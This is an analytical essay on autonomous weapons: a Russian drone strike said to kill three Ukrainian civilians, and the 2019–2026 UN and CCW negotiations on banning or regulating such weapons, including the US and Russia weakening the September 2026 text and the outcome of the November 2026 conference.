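Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone causing civilian deaths. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the deaths as the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. These descriptions are fair if they mean no one could intervene after launch, but "fully autonomous" understates the human role. An operator sent the drone to that gas station. The software was meant to choose what to hit there, and investigators said it had been trained to recognize propane tanks.

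Whether this counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how narrowly you define the target. If the target was the gas station, a person chose it and the software only chose where to strike, as in some versions of terminal guidance. If the target was a propane tank, the software chose it. The second reading is more convincing if the drone would have attacked a similar tank elsewhere after straying off course.

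The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there, killing the three people. No published account describes the software selecting them as targets. Scharre predicted in 2022 that drones would be able to use this kind of recognition effectively in five to ten years, and a drone that crashed before reaching its target is not clear evidence that they could do so sooner.

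Ukraine said that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Fedorov, by then a former minister, said that in occupied Crimea Ukraine was testing AI systems that select targets independently, though nobody had reported deaths from them. His statement is stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's claim because he had recently run the ministry and was describing a continuing program. It also fits Ukraine's official position, if a test in Crimea does not count as fielding a weapon.

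## The United Nations debate on banning or regulating autonomous weapons

Field's October 2019 report discusses the UN talks through an email from Ariel Conn, who contrasted the promises of human control that governments were making there with the turret Bruce Jette wanted to build. None of the people Field quoted in response to Jette was a diplomat, and no other report by Field on the talks has turned up.

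In November 2019, a month after Field's report, governments met in Geneva and made no progress toward negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). When they met there again seven years later, Russia and Ukraine were both reportedly testing drones that pick their own targets. The governments set themselves a deadline of 2028.

### How one government can block a treaty

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. Its rules are set out in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, and a binding agreement on autonomous weapons would probably be another protocol. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out.

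Government experts discuss autonomous weapons and draft a text, and the parties then decide what to do with it. From 2014 the parties kept renewing the talks but did not reach the consensus needed to start negotiating a treaty, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019). A meeting in December 2021 also failed. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, described it to Fortune (2021) as "a car crash."

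In November 2023 the parties asked the experts to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary code, so governments with opposite aims could work on the same draft. Human Rights Watch (2024) noted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate a protocol, and blamed a handful of military powers for repeatedly using the consensus rule to block one.

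One advantage of consensus is that a rule that passes has the support of the armies it is meant to restrain. The CCW adopted its 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons by consensus, and both Russia and the United States later joined it. But they lost little by giving up blinding lasers, whereas jamming gives armies a strong reason to want drones that work without a pilot.

### What the General Assembly can do

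The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state has a veto. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that on December 2, 2024, the Assembly passed Resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution created a new forum for discussing the weapons. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, 96 states took part in the forum's meeting in New York in May 2025.

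Support has stayed high. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favor of a resolution in 2025 in the First Committee, which handles disarmament before the full Assembly votes. The coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the committee count for October 2026. These two counts are comparable, but the 166 votes in 2024 came from the full Assembly.

None of these votes is legally binding. Only Security Council resolutions are, as Computer Weekly explained, and Russia and the United States can veto those. The Assembly could still open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. However, that treaty binds only its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

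### What each side wants

The Stop Killer Robots coalition told the First Committee in October 2025 that its more than 270 member organizations were working for a treaty "to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems," a narrower goal than the total ban its name suggests (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It was especially concerned about weapons that do not allow meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Such a treaty could allow, with limits, a gun that shoots down incoming shells, but it would ban a drone sent to kill whatever it finds near Bakhmut.

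Others who want a treaty have taken similar positions. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions." Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for a ban, wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that he did not want to ban all military uses of AI, and that some, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial. The main dispute is therefore now less about whether to ban or regulate these weapons than about whether the rules should be binding.

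France and Germany have taken middle positions. At the November 2026 conference, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. A hybrid could bring in reluctant governments, but they would probably try to move every rule that constrained them into the non-binding part.

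The United States and Russia have argued that the existing law of war is enough, or that a treaty would be premature. That law requires commanders to direct attacks at military targets, take precautions and avoid civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain. It applies whether the weapon is a rifle or an autonomous drone. A treaty based on today's machines might also forbid better ones developed later.

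The first of these arguments is partly right. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) went too far in concluding that the weapons would "remain unregulated" for at least two more years. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that commanders are still responsible for the lawful use of force. But she added that "you cannot hold a machine accountable." Existing law doesn't specify how much a commander must know about what a weapon will attack, a gap that a treaty could fill.

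### Could AI targeting save civilians?

One argument against a ban is that software might make fewer mistakes than soldiers under stress, as Jette argued in defense of the turret. An uncrewed machine can also hold its fire without risking a crew. Human control does not guarantee restraint. NPR cited a UN figure that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and described humans as still controlling such weapons, though very remotely. A rule that a person must choose each target would not by itself have prevented those deaths.

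Hinds replied that it is wrong for an algorithm to determine who lives and dies, and that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology." For anyone who accepts her argument, even very low error rates in tests would not justify the weapon, though someone who cares mainly about how many civilians die would want to see the results.

Much of the gain in accuracy is also possible without letting the machine choose targets. Terminal guidance improves the aim after a person has picked the target, and software could warn a pilot that a truck looks civilian. An autonomous drone should therefore be compared with a pilot who has the same software. Letting the machine choose mainly adds speed and the ability to work through jamming. These are military benefits that armies would want even if they didn't save civilians, though they might do so in some attacks.

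### The text of September 2026

On September 5, 2026, the 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Netherlands had led the drafting since 2024. A year earlier, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, had told the experts that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research.

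On the last day, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarized what The Washington Post and Human Rights Watch had learned about the changes. The first three changes in the table come from the Post and the others from Human Rights Watch.

| Change to the draft | Likely effect |
|---|---|
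| No requirement for people to review targets that AI identifies | The text no longer expressly forbids a drone from attacking a target that nobody has checked |
| No requirement that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" | Critics lose an explicit standard for judging an army's testing |
| No requirement to consider ethics | The ICRC's moral objection has less support in the text |
| No references to design and development | The text is mainly about how armies use a weapon, not how they build it |
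| No references to explainability and traceability | Investigators have less of a basis for demanding records of an attack |
| International humanitarian law in place of international law generally | Human rights law, which also covers policing, gets less attention |

The fourth change would have suited Jette, who wanted to build the whole firing sequence before adding the stops. Rules that apply only to the use of autonomous weapons would not prevent an army from doing that.

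The text still treats human control and judgment as necessary for complying with international law and restricts weapons that cannot operate within the law of war. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered this enough to start negotiating a treaty, although the text did not reflect all the progress made in the talks. That seems right because negotiators could restore the deleted safeguards, but under the consensus rule they would need the agreement of the two governments that removed them.

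A shared definition is still progress because it weakens the objection, raised in one Bulletin article, that nobody could sensibly regulate these weapons before agreeing on what they are. But a definition determines only which machines the rules cover, and governments that accept it can still disagree about how much human control to require.

Verification is harder. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, which an engineer can change after the inspectors leave. Wreckage and video rarely show who chose a target, so the loss of traceability may be the most serious in the table. A duty to keep records of what the operator saw and approved would have given investigators something specific to ask for, and a missing record would have been suspicious, though an army could still forge or withhold its records.

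### The November 2026 conference

The parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the text. Such conferences happen only every five years, and supporters of controls called this one the last best chance to agree on rules in time, according to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year. Partway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a count of 98 supporters. That would be about three-quarters of the parties if all 98 belong to the convention, but the count may include some states that were only open to the idea.

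Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. A dispute over observers' rights also disrupted the opening, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc, citing Politico, wrote that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations held informal talks instead.

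The United States proposed five more years of talks, which would cover only optional guidelines and not new legal limits. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the negotiators announced a compromise. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, and their experts have until 2028 to present the results. The decision does not require the instrument to be binding, according to Stanciuc. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

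Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Elaborating an instrument goes further than the 2023 task of drawing up elements for one, and the new deadline is three years earlier than the Americans wanted. But the parties have again left open whether the instrument will be binding. In October 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. Formal treaty negotiations will not have started when Guterres leaves office at the end of the year.

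### Would a treaty bind the states most able to break it?

Supporters of a treaty could wait for 2028 or go ahead without the military powers. Stop Killer Robots has already urged governments to negotiate "with all those who are willing." A treaty made that way could be strict, because Russia and the United States would not be there to weaken it, but it would bind them only if they joined.

A treaty banning autonomous weapons might have some effect even if major military powers didn't join. Members could refuse to buy or export the weapons or to host them on their territory, which would cause trouble for an ally that relied on them. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which campaigners won outside the CCW, made many governments ashamed to use those mines, even though Russia and the United States never joined.

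Autonomous drones would be harder to suppress in this way. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy for individuals, criminal groups and other nonstate actors to buy or even make. She was arguing for quick action, but this easy access also gives reason to doubt how much a treaty could achieve. The minicomputer in the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia is an ordinary commercial product, and a ban on selling it would hurt many civilian users.

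A ban that only careful governments obeyed could also leave them at a disadvantage. Ukraine is short of soldiers and is fighting Russia, which did the most to obstruct the November talks. Ukraine would have little reason to give up a weapon that Russia kept.
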